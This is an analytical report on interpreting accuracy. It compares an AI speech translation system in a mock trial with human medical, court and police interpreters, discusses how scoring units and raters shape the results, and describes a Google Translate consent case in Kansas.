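| Error | Simultaneous, English to Romanian | Consecutive, English to Romanian | Consecutive, Romanian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 4.19 | 2.86 | 3.54 |
| Omission | 0.18 | 3.77 | 7.55 |
| Addition | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Style and register | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| All errors | 6.37 | 8.86 | 12.38 |
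| Accuracy | 93.63% | 91.14% | 87.62% |

In simultaneous mode, the system left out very little but distorted a lot. In consecutive mode, omission was the largest problem in both directions. From Romanian into English, the deduction of 7.55 means at least seven or eight omissions per 100 words, even if the raters gave every one the maximum weight. The system produced no output for one question put to the witness, "Where had you been earlier that day?" It translated another, "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?", into Romanian as "When did you wake up?", which a witness could answer without anyone noticing that the question had changed.

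Consecutive translation went worse even though the system doesn't have to keep up with a speaker, possibly because of the type of speech. The simultaneous results probably come from the lawyers' speeches and the consecutive ones from the questioning of the witness. If so, the consecutive system had to handle short turns that alternated between two languages. The results therefore don't show that simultaneous translation is safer in general. Automatic scores ranked the three conditions in the same order.

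For comparison, Braun and Singureanu quote accuracies of 97.93% to 98.24% for professional conference interpreters. These figures match those in a study by Rodríguez González and colleagues in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Interpreting Technologies SAY IT AGAIN 2023*, edited by Corpas Pastor and Hidalgo-Ternero (2023). Sixteen professionals, working remotely, interpreted speeches about the European Green Deal from English into Spanish or French and averaged 98.24% on speeches with dense vocabulary and 97.93% on fast ones. By these figures, the system in the mock trial lost three to seven times as many points per 100 words as the interpreters did.

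The comparison is loose because the humans interpreted political speeches with no cross-examination, worked into different languages, and also lost points for hesitations. Braun and Singureanu plan to include human interpreting of simulated hearings, which would allow a proper comparison, but the published human figures come from other speech. They also cite a pilot study of people who translate aloud to produce live subtitles, in which a high performer scored 96.3% and a low performer 94.4%. Even the low performer scored slightly higher than the system's best result.

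The professional interpreters averaged just below the 98% pass mark on fast speeches. This may mean that experienced conference interpreters are not good enough for live subtitles, that 98% is too strict for fast speech in another language, or that the score measures something too different from interpreting for the pass mark to apply.

### What an average hides

Suppose a witness's statement comes to 1,000 words in English, and the translation turns "I did not take the bag" into "I took the bag". The rater deducts 1 point, so the accuracy is 99.9%. Four slightly unnatural phrases would lower the score by the same amount. At a pass mark of 98%, the statement could contain twenty such reversals and still pass.

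Accuracy also depends on the length of the passage. If a 15-word Spanish version of the nurse's instruction has "fifty" in place of "fifteen", its accuracy is 93.3%. In a 1,000-word consultation with no other errors, the same mistake leaves the accuracy at 99.9%, although the patient still goes home with the wrong dose.

Heavier weights help only a little. Under MQM's 5:1 weighting, the lost negation would count as much as five minor errors, compared with four in NTR. In a scheme with only minor and major errors, it would count the same as any other major error, such as a missing sentence about parking. An evaluator could deduct 100 points for a lost negation, but the average score would then depend almost entirely on how many of these rare errors a short test happened to contain.

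A high average accuracy can hide many small errors. The interpreters studied by Rodríguez González and colleagues averaged about 98% but made 1,031 errors in 32 performances of roughly five minutes each, or about 32 errors per performance. Just over half were omissions. When the researchers showed the interpreters a live transcript of the source, the number of errors fell by 28% to 745, but average accuracy rose by only 0.68 percentage points on the dense speeches and 0.25 on the fast ones.

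Equal scores may also result from different errors. Korybski and colleagues compared interpreters at the European Parliament with a semi-automated method, in which a person repeated the English speech clearly into speech recognition software and a program translated the text. On one speech, both French versions scored 99.3%, although the interpreter lost 3.5 points and the semi-automated version lost 4.25, so the semi-automated version must have been longer. Across the study, the interpreters made more omissions, and the semi-automated output contained more errors of style and grammar, most of them minor. Listeners who need every condition in a contract would therefore choose a different version from listeners who want a pleasant talk.

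The simplest remedy is to report critical errors separately and fail any system that makes even one. Braun and Singureanu describe an evaluation in which the World Health Organization treated a single reputational risk as grounds for elimination. A clinic could apply the same rule to errors in doses and negations. A system that averages 99% would then fail if it turned "do not take" into "take".

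### How the unit changes the result

Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker show how much a score depends on the unit counted. In their example, a speaker says that you have to "put out a good performance" and that it's a stepping stone. The speech is full of "you know", "I mean" and "isn't it, really?", which the subtitles leave out. The subtitles score 52% if words are counted, but 100% if ideas are counted, because the message is intact. An examiner of court interpreters might well have chosen "isn't it" as a scoring unit, because the exams specifically test whether candidates keep tag questions.

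The range can be even wider for the Surrey sentence. The first row below shows the NTR result, and the other rows show results for the same Romanian output using different units.

| What the evaluator counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Words, with deductions weighted by severity | 85.5% |
| The whole sentence, right or wrong | 0% |
| "Unless and until", "satisfies", "property" and "permanently" as scoring units | 25% |
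| "Dishonestly", "belonging to another" and "permanently" as scoring units | 100% |

An evaluator who chose scoring units without considering the legal test could unintentionally create something close to the last exam. The World Health Organization used a compromise. Its raters gave each segment of one or two sentences 1 for good, 0.5 for poor or 0 for unacceptable, and the pass mark was 75%. This limits how much one bad segment can lower the average, but a segment with one fatal error scores the same as one with six.

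Raters also have to decide which changes to forgive. NTR allows "effective editions", changes that lose nothing or even help the listener, without a penalty. Korybski and colleagues give the example of an interpreter who replaced the names of two European Union programmes with "these two strategies", which was clear from the context. In a court exam, this replacement would have counted as an error if the names were scoring units.

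### Do raters agree?

A score also depends on who gives it. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker report that when ten evaluators tried out NTR, their scores differed by an average of 0.3 on a ten-point scale. Each step on that scale is 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, so the difference was about 0.12 percentage points. Most of the disagreements were about form, especially style, where the deductions are small.

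Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker argue that disagreements of this kind hardly matter because, by their calculation, evaluators of a 1,500-word programme would have to disagree about 40 minor errors before the result moved by one step. By their own formula, 24 would be enough, since 0.4% of 1,500 words is 6 points. Eight would be enough if one evaluator called the errors minor and another called them critical. Close totals also don't prove that evaluators found the same errors, because one may have marked a lost condition where another marked two clumsy phrases.

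Different schemes can also agree because they share penalties. Alonso-Bacigalupe reports a pilot in which Alba Fernández graded one professional's interpretation of a 17-minute speech with NTR and two other schemes. One of those two had no numerical penalties, so Fernández used the other's. The three scores were 8, 7 and 8 out of 10, but the agreement between the two schemes with shared penalties is not independent, and one performance is very little evidence.

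Court examiners handle disagreement by adding raters. Three people score each section of the federal exam, and a lead rater checks their scores. In New Jersey, a unit counts as wrong only if every examiner agrees that it is. This rule protects a candidate's livelihood, but a safety test of software should do the opposite and take a second look if even one competent rater doubts a dose. Korybski and colleagues had two evaluators for each language discuss their differences and agree on one set of scores. Training, alignment and marking took about 120 hours for four languages and three short speeches. The evaluators knew which versions came from interpreters.

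Braun and Singureanu give no figure for agreement between raters, and some of their deductions on the presumption of innocence are debatable. Strict marking could therefore explain part of the gap between their system and the conference interpreters, but is unlikely to explain all of it. More lenient raters would have to cancel about two-thirds of the deductions to bring even the system's best result up to the interpreters' average on fast speeches.

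## How often medical interpreters err and with what harm

In the larger studies of recorded medical visits, human interpreters averaged about thirty errors a visit. Most probably did little damage, but some changed a dose or reversed the description of a symptom. An AI system could therefore make many errors and still do no worse than the person it replaces. The comparison depends on whether that person is a trained interpreter or a patient's relative, because the two differ a great deal in accuracy.

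### Professionals, relatives and no interpreter

In 2003, Flores and colleagues published the first of two studies of Spanish-speaking families in American paediatric care, analysing audiotapes of 13 visits. According to *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, 63% of the errors had a potential clinical consequence. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies, told a mother to put the antibiotic amoxicillin in her child's ears, and said that a cream for a facial rash should go on the whole body. Errors were more likely to have potential consequences when made by ad hoc interpreters, untrained people who happen to be there, such as relatives or bilingual nurses. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites an 11-year-old who made 58 errors while interpreting at a sibling's visit, 84% of them with potential consequences.

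The second study, in 2012, was larger. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* reports that the researchers found 1,884 errors in 57 emergency visits, or 33 per visit, and that 18% had potential clinical consequences. They counted omissions, additions, substitutions, editorial comments and "false fluency", which means making up a term, such as "ear-o" for *oreja*, the Spanish for ear. The share of errors with potential consequences was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% in the ten visits without an interpreter. These are shares of the errors made and don't measure how much each side understood, so they don't show that a relative is no better than no interpreter.

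Training made a big difference among the professionals, but years of experience did not. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for the rest. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023), in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, report that 2% of the better-trained group's errors had potential consequences, compared with 12% of the others'. Very roughly, that is one such error every four visits for the better trained and four per visit for the others. However, only 20 of the visits had a professional interpreter, and people who get more training may differ in other ways.

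*Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) compared in-person professional, video professional and ad hoc interpreting, using 2005 recordings from a public hospital clinic in California. The same professional staff interpreted in person and by video, after a 40-hour course and an exam. The ad hoc interpreters were four adult children and a nurse. The researchers divided the visits into 2,944 "text units", stretches of continuous speech that ranged from a phrase to several paragraphs. The per-visit figures below are calculated from the paper's rounded results.

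| | Professional, in person | Professional, by video | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| Text units with an error | 25% | 23% | 54% |
| Text units with an omission | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| Text units in which the interpreter answered for someone else | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Errors per visit | 26 | 19 | 64 |
| Errors of moderate or high clinical significance | 3% | 7% | 8% |
| Such errors per visit | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5 |

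The ad hoc interpreters often answered questions themselves. When one clinician asked how often a patient had chest pain, the interpreter replied without asking the patient. In the last two rows, an ad hoc interpreter's error was about as likely to be serious as a video interpreter's, but ad hoc interpreters made more than three times as many errors per visit, so comparing only the share of errors that were serious can mislead.

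The figures for serious errors are weak evidence because two of the groups had only five visits. Nápoles and colleagues state that in-person professionals had significantly lower odds of such an error than ad hoc interpreters, but their adjusted estimate of −0.06 (95% confidence interval −1.05 to 0.92) doesn't support this. An odds ratio can't be negative, so these figures must be logarithms of odds ratios. Zero then means no difference, and the interval includes zero. The evidence for a difference in the overall error rate is much stronger.

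Patients gave in-person professional interpreters and ad hoc interpreters the same average rating, 3.4 out of 5, though the ad hoc interpreters made errors twice as often.

### Difficult conversations and long turns

Even certified interpreters can change the meaning of a conversation. Pham and colleagues studied ten family conferences in intensive care units at two hospitals. The interpreters were certified by Washington state, and the conferences came from a larger study of meetings likely to deal with the end of life, according to *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008), a post on the palliative care blog Pallimed. Kleinpell's *How Effective is Communication in the ICU* (2008) reports that the interpreters altered 322 of 583 passages (55%). Some alterations changed the description of the disease or the prognosis. Others left out the clinicians' recommendations,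 the family's wishes for care, or a question. Of the alterations the researchers thought would affect the meeting's purpose, 93% hindered it and 7% helped.

Parente, Robles and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Team Practices and Interpreter Alterations on Family-Centered Rounds*, recorded ten hospital ward rounds with Spanish-speaking families and found at least one alteration in 72% of 529 interpreted segments. When clinicians spoke more sentences before pausing, interpreters lost more information and more of the remarks meant to support the family or involve it in decisions.

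Simultaneous interpreting should reduce errors because the interpreter has less to remember. Gany and colleagues (2007) compared remote simultaneous interpreting with consecutive and ad hoc interpreting in scripted consultations, and Kwan and colleagues report fewer errors with the simultaneous method. An earlier trial, *Eliminating language barriers for non-English-speaking patients* (Hornberger, Gibson and colleagues, 1996), found a smaller benefit. Remote simultaneous interpreting produced 12% fewer inaccuracies when interpreting physicians and 13% fewer when interpreting mothers than consecutive interpreting in the room, though the result for physicians was compatible with no difference. Mothers and physicians preferred the simultaneous service, but the interpreters preferred consecutive interpreting.

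Omission is the most common error in most of these studies. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* (2025) cites recordings of Spanish, Hmong and Japanese interpreting in which omissions and editorial comments caused most of the inaccuracies. The exception is *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* (2019), for which Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues recorded 20 emergency interviews in Tehran with relatives interpreting between Persian and Azeri. They found 41 additions but only 14 omissions. Relatives who lived with the patient added the most, presumably because they knew the most about the illness. Their additions may well have been true, but the doctor would have taken them for the patient's own account.

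### Who decides that an error matters

Linguists can identify an omission, but judging what it might do to the patient takes medical knowledge. In the California study, two behavioural scientists coded each text unit as accurate or as one of six kinds of error. Two internists (specialists in adult medicine) then rated how far each error could have affected clinical decisions or outcomes: not at all, mildly, moderately or highly. None of the coders knew which kind of interpreter they were assessing.

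Two of the errors show how the scale worked. A patient said in Spanish that he was short of breath and that his chest did not hurt. The interpreter told the clinician, "He has pain, chest pain", and the internists rated this error moderately significant. In another visit, a physician said that a patient could take two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours. The interpreter said every four hours, which raises the daily maximum from eight tablets to twelve, or about 6 grams of acetaminophen. The internists rated this error highly significant.

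Both ratings are open to argument. An interpreter who reports chest pain that a breathless patient has just denied could send the doctor looking for the wrong illness, so some physicians would surely rate that error as more severe. Nápoles and colleagues took their scale from Gany and colleagues but dropped the top category, "potentially life threatening", because they saw no errors that severe. Yet a patient who kept taking 6 grams of acetaminophen a day could suffer serious liver damage.

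The researchers settled disagreements between the two internists by discussion and do not report how often they occurred. Labaf and colleagues do report agreement between their two raters, both physicians who spoke Azeri. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for omissions but only 0.58 and 0.69 for mistranslations in the two directions. Both raters found 13 omissions in the translations into Persian, but one considered five of them significant and the other six. The kappa of 1.00 therefore seems to reflect agreement on which omissions occurred, not on which ones mattered.

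Labaf and colleagues also say that the raters considered about half of all errors important, but their table shows 22 of 61 for one rater and 23 of 66 for the other, just over a third in each case.

### Why the rates differ so much

In the first study by Flores and colleagues, 63% of errors were clinically significant. *Alterations in medical interpretation during routine primary care* (Jackson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2011), which covered 38 patients speaking five languages, reported only 5%. Interpreters are unlikely to differ that much between clinics, so much of the gap must come from differences in the patients and methods.

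| Study | Setting | Unit | How often errors occurred | Share judged to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores, 2003 | Paediatric visits | Visit | Similar to Nápoles | 63% of errors |
| Flores, 2012 | Paediatric emergencies | Visit | 33 per visit | 18% of errors |
| Pham, 2008 | Intensive care conferences | Passage | 55% of passages | 85% of omissions from clinicians' speech |
| Jackson and colleagues | Routine primary care | Utterance | 31% of utterances | 5% of alterations |
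| Nápoles and colleagues | Primary care | Text unit | 30% of units, 27 per visit | 7% of errors |
| Parente and colleagues | Paediatric ward rounds | Segment | 72% of segments | 41% of altered segments |
| Labaf and colleagues | Emergency interviews | Interview | About 3 per interview | 35–36% of errors |

The length of the unit affects the second-last column. If an interpreter makes an error in one sentence out of ten, at random, 10% of single-sentence units contain an error. If each unit is a clinician's turn of five sentences, 41% do, so the published rate is four times as high for the same interpreting. Nápoles and colleagues also recorded only the most serious error in each unit, so a long unit with three errors counted as one error.

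The percentages in the last column depend on how significant an error must be to count. The 7% in the California study includes only errors rated moderately or highly significant. The average rating was 1.67 on what must be a scale from 1 to 4, so the internists must have rated about half of the errors as mildly significant. Including those would raise the share from 7% to more than half, not far below the 63% that Flores and colleagues reported.

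Researchers also assessed different kinds of harm. Jackson and colleagues looked for consequences for evaluation and treatment. Pham and colleagues, who studied intensive care conferences, asked whether an interpreter's alteration affected the goals of the conference. An interpreter who omits a doctor's expression of sympathy could affect those goals without changing the treatment.

The setting also accounts for some of the variation. An interpreter can make more errors, and more that matter, in a family conference about a dying patient than in a routine blood pressure check. The method may partly explain the low count in Tehran, because the interviews lasted only about 15 minutes and the raters tallied errors as they listened, without noting the exact words.

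### Potential harm and actual harm

In all these studies, the raters judged what harm an error could have caused. They did not check whether any patient took twelve tablets a day. A pharmacist might have corrected the dose, or the patient might have needed only two tablets. The raters could also have underestimated harm, since an omission that looks trivial in a transcript may have hidden the one symptom that mattered.

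Researchers have traced harm to interpreting errors mostly in single cases. The National Academy of Medicine's *Language Interpretation and Translation* describes the medical and financial consequences of a "catastrophic missed interpretation" in the first medical history taken from an 18-year-old Spanish speaker. Hospital-wide studies can count harm, but they rarely link it to what an interpreter said. Nápoles and colleagues cite a study of six hospitals in which adverse events were more likely to involve physical harm, and to result from communication errors, when the patient had limited English. Kwan and colleagues describe a study in which 24.3% of patients who had no interpreter at admission or discharge were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those who had one at both. But the difference may reflect which patients hospitals call interpreters for, and three other studies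 found no link between interpreter use and readmission.

A more practical approach is to check whether errors reach the medical record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) used five scripted consultations with 20 deliberate interpreter errors and checked which ones appeared in the notes that two AI programs wrote from the recordings. Testers could do the same with a translation system's errors, though an error in a note doesn't show that a patient was harmed.

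### What a fair comparison with AI needs

These published rates can't serve as a pass mark for AI. A system with errors in 20% of its sentences has not beaten the California professionals, who made errors in about 25% of text units, because a text unit can be several paragraphs long. A fair comparison requires the system and the interpreters to translate the same speech, and the same raters to score both using the same unit and threshold for harm. The raters also shouldn't know which output came from the machine.

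It is hard to compare human interpreters and software on the same speech, because people talk differently when an interpreter is present. *The Use of Automated Machine Translation to Translate Figurative Language* compared psychiatric interviews through a human interpreter with interviews in the patient's own language, which software then translated. With an interpreter present, patients used fewer figures of speech and spoke about half as many words per minute. Some of that drop may be due to the time taken up by the interpreter's own turns. Even so, the software had more figurative language to translate, so comparing error rates from the two sets of interviews would favour the human interpreter.

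Scripted consultations, like those Gany and colleagues used, solve this problem. If actors perform the script live, both the interpreter and the system can also ask them to say a dose again.

Testers must also say what they are comparing the system with. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026) compares the app with trained professionals. This is the right standard for a hospital that has them, but many patients get someone else or nobody. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* (2026) cites an Australian study in which staff had documented an interpreter at only one of 78 emergency visits by patients with limited English, though they may have used others without recording it. In *Communication across language barriers in Nordic paediatric oncology care* (2025), only 27% of staff said they often used interpreters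 to explain procedures and examinations, and some used children as interpreters.

In American hospitals, by contrast, ad hoc interpreters took part in only 4% of interpreted encounters in a recent study cited in *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* (Martin, 2026), though they were once the most common choice. In a survey of 861 US hospitals, 92% had telephone interpreting and 68% had interpreters on site.

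An AI system that made errors in 40% of text units on the same visits as the California interpreters would do better than the relatives and the untrained nurse, who erred in 54%, but much worse than the professionals. A clinic with no interpreter and no telephone service might reasonably consider it if it also made fewer serious errors. A hospital that could reach a professional by phone but used the system instead would be accepting more errors to save money or time.

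## What changes of wording and style do in court and police interpreting

Doctors mainly need facts from their patients, but jurors also have to decide whether to believe a witness, and they judge partly by how the witness speaks. An interpreter who turns "I think it was six" into "It was six" keeps the hour but makes the witness sound surer. Lawyers phrase their questions for effect, and police officers use courtesy and small talk to win a suspect's cooperation. An interpreter or AI system that gets every fact right can therefore still affect the outcome by changing how something is said.

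### How listeners judge a hesitant witness

The earliest evidence comes from witnesses who had no interpreter. In the summer of 1974, researchers recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham County, North Carolina. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind) describes a "powerless" style that was most common among poor and uneducated witnesses. It combines hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations, intensifiers such as "very", a questioning tone and polite forms such as "sir". A witness with this style might say a wait lasted "about, uh, twenty minutes", where a "powerful" speaker would say "Twenty minutes."

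Conley and colleagues had actors record one witness's testimony in its original powerless style, then again with the same facts but with most of the features of that style removed. Each of 96 undergraduates heard one of four tapes and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

| Average rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
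| Truthful | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in how convincing the woman was, which narrowly missed significance. But the tapes differed a great deal. The woman's powerless version contained about ten hedges and hesitations a minute, and her powerful version about two. An interpreter who dropped an occasional "um" would presumably have less effect, but the experiment can't show how much less. It also can't show which feature caused the differences, because all the features changed together.

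### What court interpreters change

*The Bilingual Courtroom* (Berk-Seligson) draws on seven months of observation in American federal, state and municipal courts, with 114 hours of recordings of Spanish interpreting. Interpreters made questions and answers harsher or softer than the originals and added or removed blame. Most didn't realise they were doing it. Interpreters overwhelmingly regarded vocabulary as their main linguistic problem.

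Grammar can shift blame without changing the event described. A Spanish speaker can say "se me cayó el vaso", which presents the glass falling as something that happened to the speaker. "I dropped the glass" is a normal English translation, but in a dispute over who was careless, it sounds more like an admission than the Spanish does.

In *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, Berk-Seligson (2002) also tested how mock jurors reacted to Spanish testimony interpreted into English, and found that an interpreter could change how polite a witness sounded and, with it, the jurors' impression of the witness. The Open University's *Remaining impartial* summarises mock-juror findings that appear to come from the same research. Jurors thought better of witnesses when the interpreter turned "No" into "No, sir" or used more formal English than the witness's Spanish. They generally rated witnesses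 as less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter used the passive voice, and they took hedges as a sign of uncertainty. The summary reports the direction of these effects but gives no figures for their size.

"Sir" helped witnesses here, although it was part of the style that hurt them in the North Carolina experiment. Both results can be right if the harm in North Carolina came from the hedges and hesitations.

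Sandra Hale's *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* examines 17 local court hearings in Australia with Spanish-speaking witnesses. According to a review by Angermeyer (2005), interpreters omitted the discourse markers "well", "now" and "you see" from lawyers' questions "almost systematically". Lawyers used "well" and "see" to introduce questions in cross-examination. Interpreters also turned some "I put it to you that ..." statements into ordinary questions, which put less pressure on the witness. Part of the difficulty was that some English tag questions, such as "didn't you?", have no Spanish equivalent with the same force.

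Hale's *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses' testimonies?* (2002) concludes that interpreters tended to get the content right but constantly altered the style, sometimes to the witness's advantage and sometimes not. They removed many of the witnesses' repetitions, pauses and hedges, but added their own hesitations when they struggled. They also sometimes left out a witness's challenge to the lawyer.

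Hale then asked bilinguals to rate the Spanish answers and their English versions, and law students to rate different English versions of the same answer. Both groups preferred the powerful style. When the English kept the witness's hesitations and hedges, its ratings were similar to those of the Spanish. This suggests that an interpreter can preserve the impression a witness makes. But Angermeyer objects that Hale relies heavily on percentages without testing their statistical significance, and doubts that findings about Spanish apply to every other language.

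Reproducing style is also difficult. In research involving experienced conference interpreters and translators, *Translatability of speech style in court interpreting* found that faithfully rendering hesitations, repetitions, incoherence and non-standard language was highly demanding.

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Specialised Experts in Court*, tested 50 professional Mandarin–English interpreters on a simulated Australian drug trial held over Zoom. Two raters marked each hedge, filler, discourse marker and similar feature as accurate, partly accurate, or lost. If an interpreter translated a statement containing the Mandarin for "I think" but left out the doubt, the raters marked the hedge as only partly accurate. Interpreters did better in consecutive than in simultaneous mode, and more experienced interpreters scored higher. One of the less qualified interpreters admitted leaving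 out many instances of "like" and "uh" because they were unsure the words mattered.

Software may well leave out hesitations by default too. Speech recognisers often drop "um" and "uh" from transcripts, so in a cascade the translation program may never receive them.

### Whether mock jurors predict real verdicts

People in these experiments mostly heard a short recording and filled in a questionnaire. Real jurors may listen for days, see other evidence, hear the witness cross-examined and then argue with one another. Conley and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were students who gave their opinions individually. They cite research in which jurors' first judgments largely predicted the jury's verdict, but they did not test this themselves.

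*Well…ah…* comes closer to a trial because its mock jurors gave verdicts. When a prosecution witness testified in Spanish through an interpreter, 47% of jurors convicted the defendant if the testimony contained no hedges or hesitations, compared with 34% if it did. An interpreter who removed this witness's hedges and hesitations would therefore have helped the prosecution. The effect also depended on the juror's dominant language, so it may vary a good deal between juries.

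Having an interpreter seems to matter less than what the interpreter does. In the same experiment, the rate of guilty verdicts did not depend on whether the witness testified in English or through an interpreter. *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else* reports that mock jurors' perceptions of a defendant did not change as predicted when he spoke through an interpreter. But in a study of 447 mock jurors, *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, Hale, Martschuk and colleagues found that consecutive interpreting gave a more favourable impression of the accused's evidence than simultaneous interpreting.

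In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, listeners unexpectedly rated testimony as more credible, honest and persuasive when the interpreter had a foreign accent, though the paper itself raises concerns about the method.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to say that a missing "um" changes the chance of conviction by 13 percentage points. But it doesn't justify ignoring style, because an evaluator who can't predict whether a change will help or hurt a witness has no grounds for calling it harmless.

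Angermeyer has a different objection, which would hold even if the effects were large. People who speak in a powerless style are not necessarily less honest or intelligent, so an interpreter who imitates the style helps to reproduce a prejudice. Angermeyer especially criticizes Hale's suggestion that interpreters should make deliberate errors to match a witness's errors, some of which are normal in non-standard varieties of Spanish. The objection is persuasive for grammar and dialect, which have little bearing on whether testimony is true, but less persuasive for hedges. A witness who says "I think it was him" has told the court that the identification is uncertain, so an interpreter who removes "I think" has changed the evidence.

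### Trained interpreters and bilinguals in police interviews

Police often use bilingual staff as interpreters. *Interpreting in Interrogations and in Court* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2019) describes an experiment in Sydney with 45 trained interpreters and 55 untrained bilinguals, all English–Spanish speakers. Actors played a detective and a suspect in a scripted interview about a kilogram of methylamphetamine found at the suspect's home. The interview had 60 questions and answers and lasted 25 to 30 minutes. The actors did not know who had training.

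The script included attempts to build rapport, such as using the suspect's name, saying "don't worry", acknowledging answers and mentioning a child of the same age. Trained interpreters conveyed 85% of these verbal markers and untrained bilinguals 60%. The trained group was better at matching the speakers' pace, tone of voice and emotion, by more than one standard deviation on each measure, and made far fewer errors and omissions.

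Earlier comparisons had concentrated on the accuracy of the content, so *Interactional management in a simulated police interview* (Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk, 2020) examined how the participants managed the conversation. The untrained bilinguals often changed who was speaking to whom, for example by turning "I would like to ask you" into "He would like to ask you". Some held side conversations that shut out the detective or the suspect. Another typical fault was shortening "Can you please ask him what they found?" to "What did they find?", which asks for the same information without the courtesy.

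Half the participants received a guide to rapport before the interview. It helped the bilinguals but made no difference to the trained interpreters, who outperformed the bilinguals with or without it. Other researchers have reported conflicting results about interpreters in interviews, which Goodman-Delahunty attributes partly to unrealistic or very short tasks, failure to consider training, and small samples, in one case only six interpreters.

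Yi and colleagues found no link between formal training and the accurate rendering of style, but they tested only professionals, 48 of whom held the same level of certification. The Sydney experiment was much more likely to detect a difference because it compared professionals with people who had no training, so the two results may not conflict.

### Interpreting from a distance

Phone and video interpreters have fewer cues to work from than interpreters in the room. According to Goodman-Delahunty, they tend to use more words but convey less information, and they find it harder to judge attitudes and emotions that affect meaning. Goodman-Delahunty therefore recommends interpreting in person.

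Sabine Braun, who also worked on the Surrey court study, has compared remote with on-site interpreting in legal settings. Goodman-Delahunty writes that small samples may explain conflicting findings, and includes Braun's 2014 study of eight interpreters among the examples. Yi and colleagues cite a warning by Braun and Taylor (2012) against treating remote and on-site interpreting as equivalent.

Yi and colleagues also compared audio-only interpreting with interpreting by video. They write that the difference was not statistically significant, but their table gives a p-value of 0.016, which is significant by the usual standard. The other figures in the table are consistent with that value, so video probably did help. Some of the audio-only interpreters nevertheless said they concentrated better without a picture. An AI system that receives only sound, like a telephone interpreter, can't see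 a shrug or a nod.

### What a count of facts would miss

An evaluator who checks only names, numbers, events and negations would pass many of these changes. The examples below show why.

| Feature | Source | Target, in English gloss | Would a count of facts catch the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think it was six" | "It was six" | Only if the rater treats certainty as a fact |
| Hesitation | "Uh, six" | "Six" | No |
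| Politeness | "No" | "No, sir" | No |
| Tag question | "You saw him, didn't you?" | "Did you see him?" | No |
| Discourse marker | "Well, you were there" | "You were there" | No |
| Passive voice | "He hit me" | "I was hit" | Yes, because the attacker is missing |
| Passive voice | "He hit me" | "I was hit by him" | No |
| Person | "I would like to ask you" | "He would like to ask you" | Probably not |

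NTR would not necessarily do better, because raters need not penalize changes they think do the listener no harm. Court interpreter exams do better where test writers have chosen tag questions and intensifiers as scoring units.

The Sydney researchers used a broader marking scheme. Of 100 marks, they gave 30 to the accuracy of the content, 15 to style, 15 to verbal rapport and 10 to legal language. The remaining 30 covered correct procedure, management of the conversation and command of both languages. An interpreter who conveyed every fact but none of the style or rapport would lose up to 30 marks. The weights are a matter of judgment, and a court might give more to hedges and less to rapport. But separate marks show which kind of accuracy is missing. An evaluator could use the same script and actors to test an AI system.

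### Consent through Google Translate

Wording can have consequences that don't depend on jurors' impressions. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether a driver had understood a request to search his car.

On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very limited English. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen. The trooper testified that he had typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" and that Cruz-Zamora had agreed. The trooper searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

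Google Translate rendered a trooper's question, "Can I search the car", as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means to look for something, and when someone put the Spanish back through the program, it produced "Can I find the car". A professional interpreter testified that the translation was literally correct but not the question the trooper meant to ask. The translation contains no wrong name or number, and a rater might well have marked it as a single poor word choice.

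The court also considered the rest of the conversation. Cruz-Zamora had said nine times that he didn't understand. Just before the apparent consent, he said "No, how?", heard more typing, and then answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." The car's camera had recorded his answers, but nobody had a record of what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen. The government had to prove that consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the court held that it had not done so.

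The government then argued that the trooper had relied on Google's translation in good faith, since someone who speaks no Spanish can't tell whether a human interpreter is accurate either. The court replied that an officer might reasonably use the program to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable options existed. It excluded the drugs from evidence.

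An earlier case in Texas, *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), had the opposite outcome, although the officer had used almost the same Spanish phrase. That officer had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver had opened it. The Kansas court saw no comparable sign that Cruz-Zamora understood. The same mistranslation can therefore be harmless or decide a case, depending on what else helps the listener understand.

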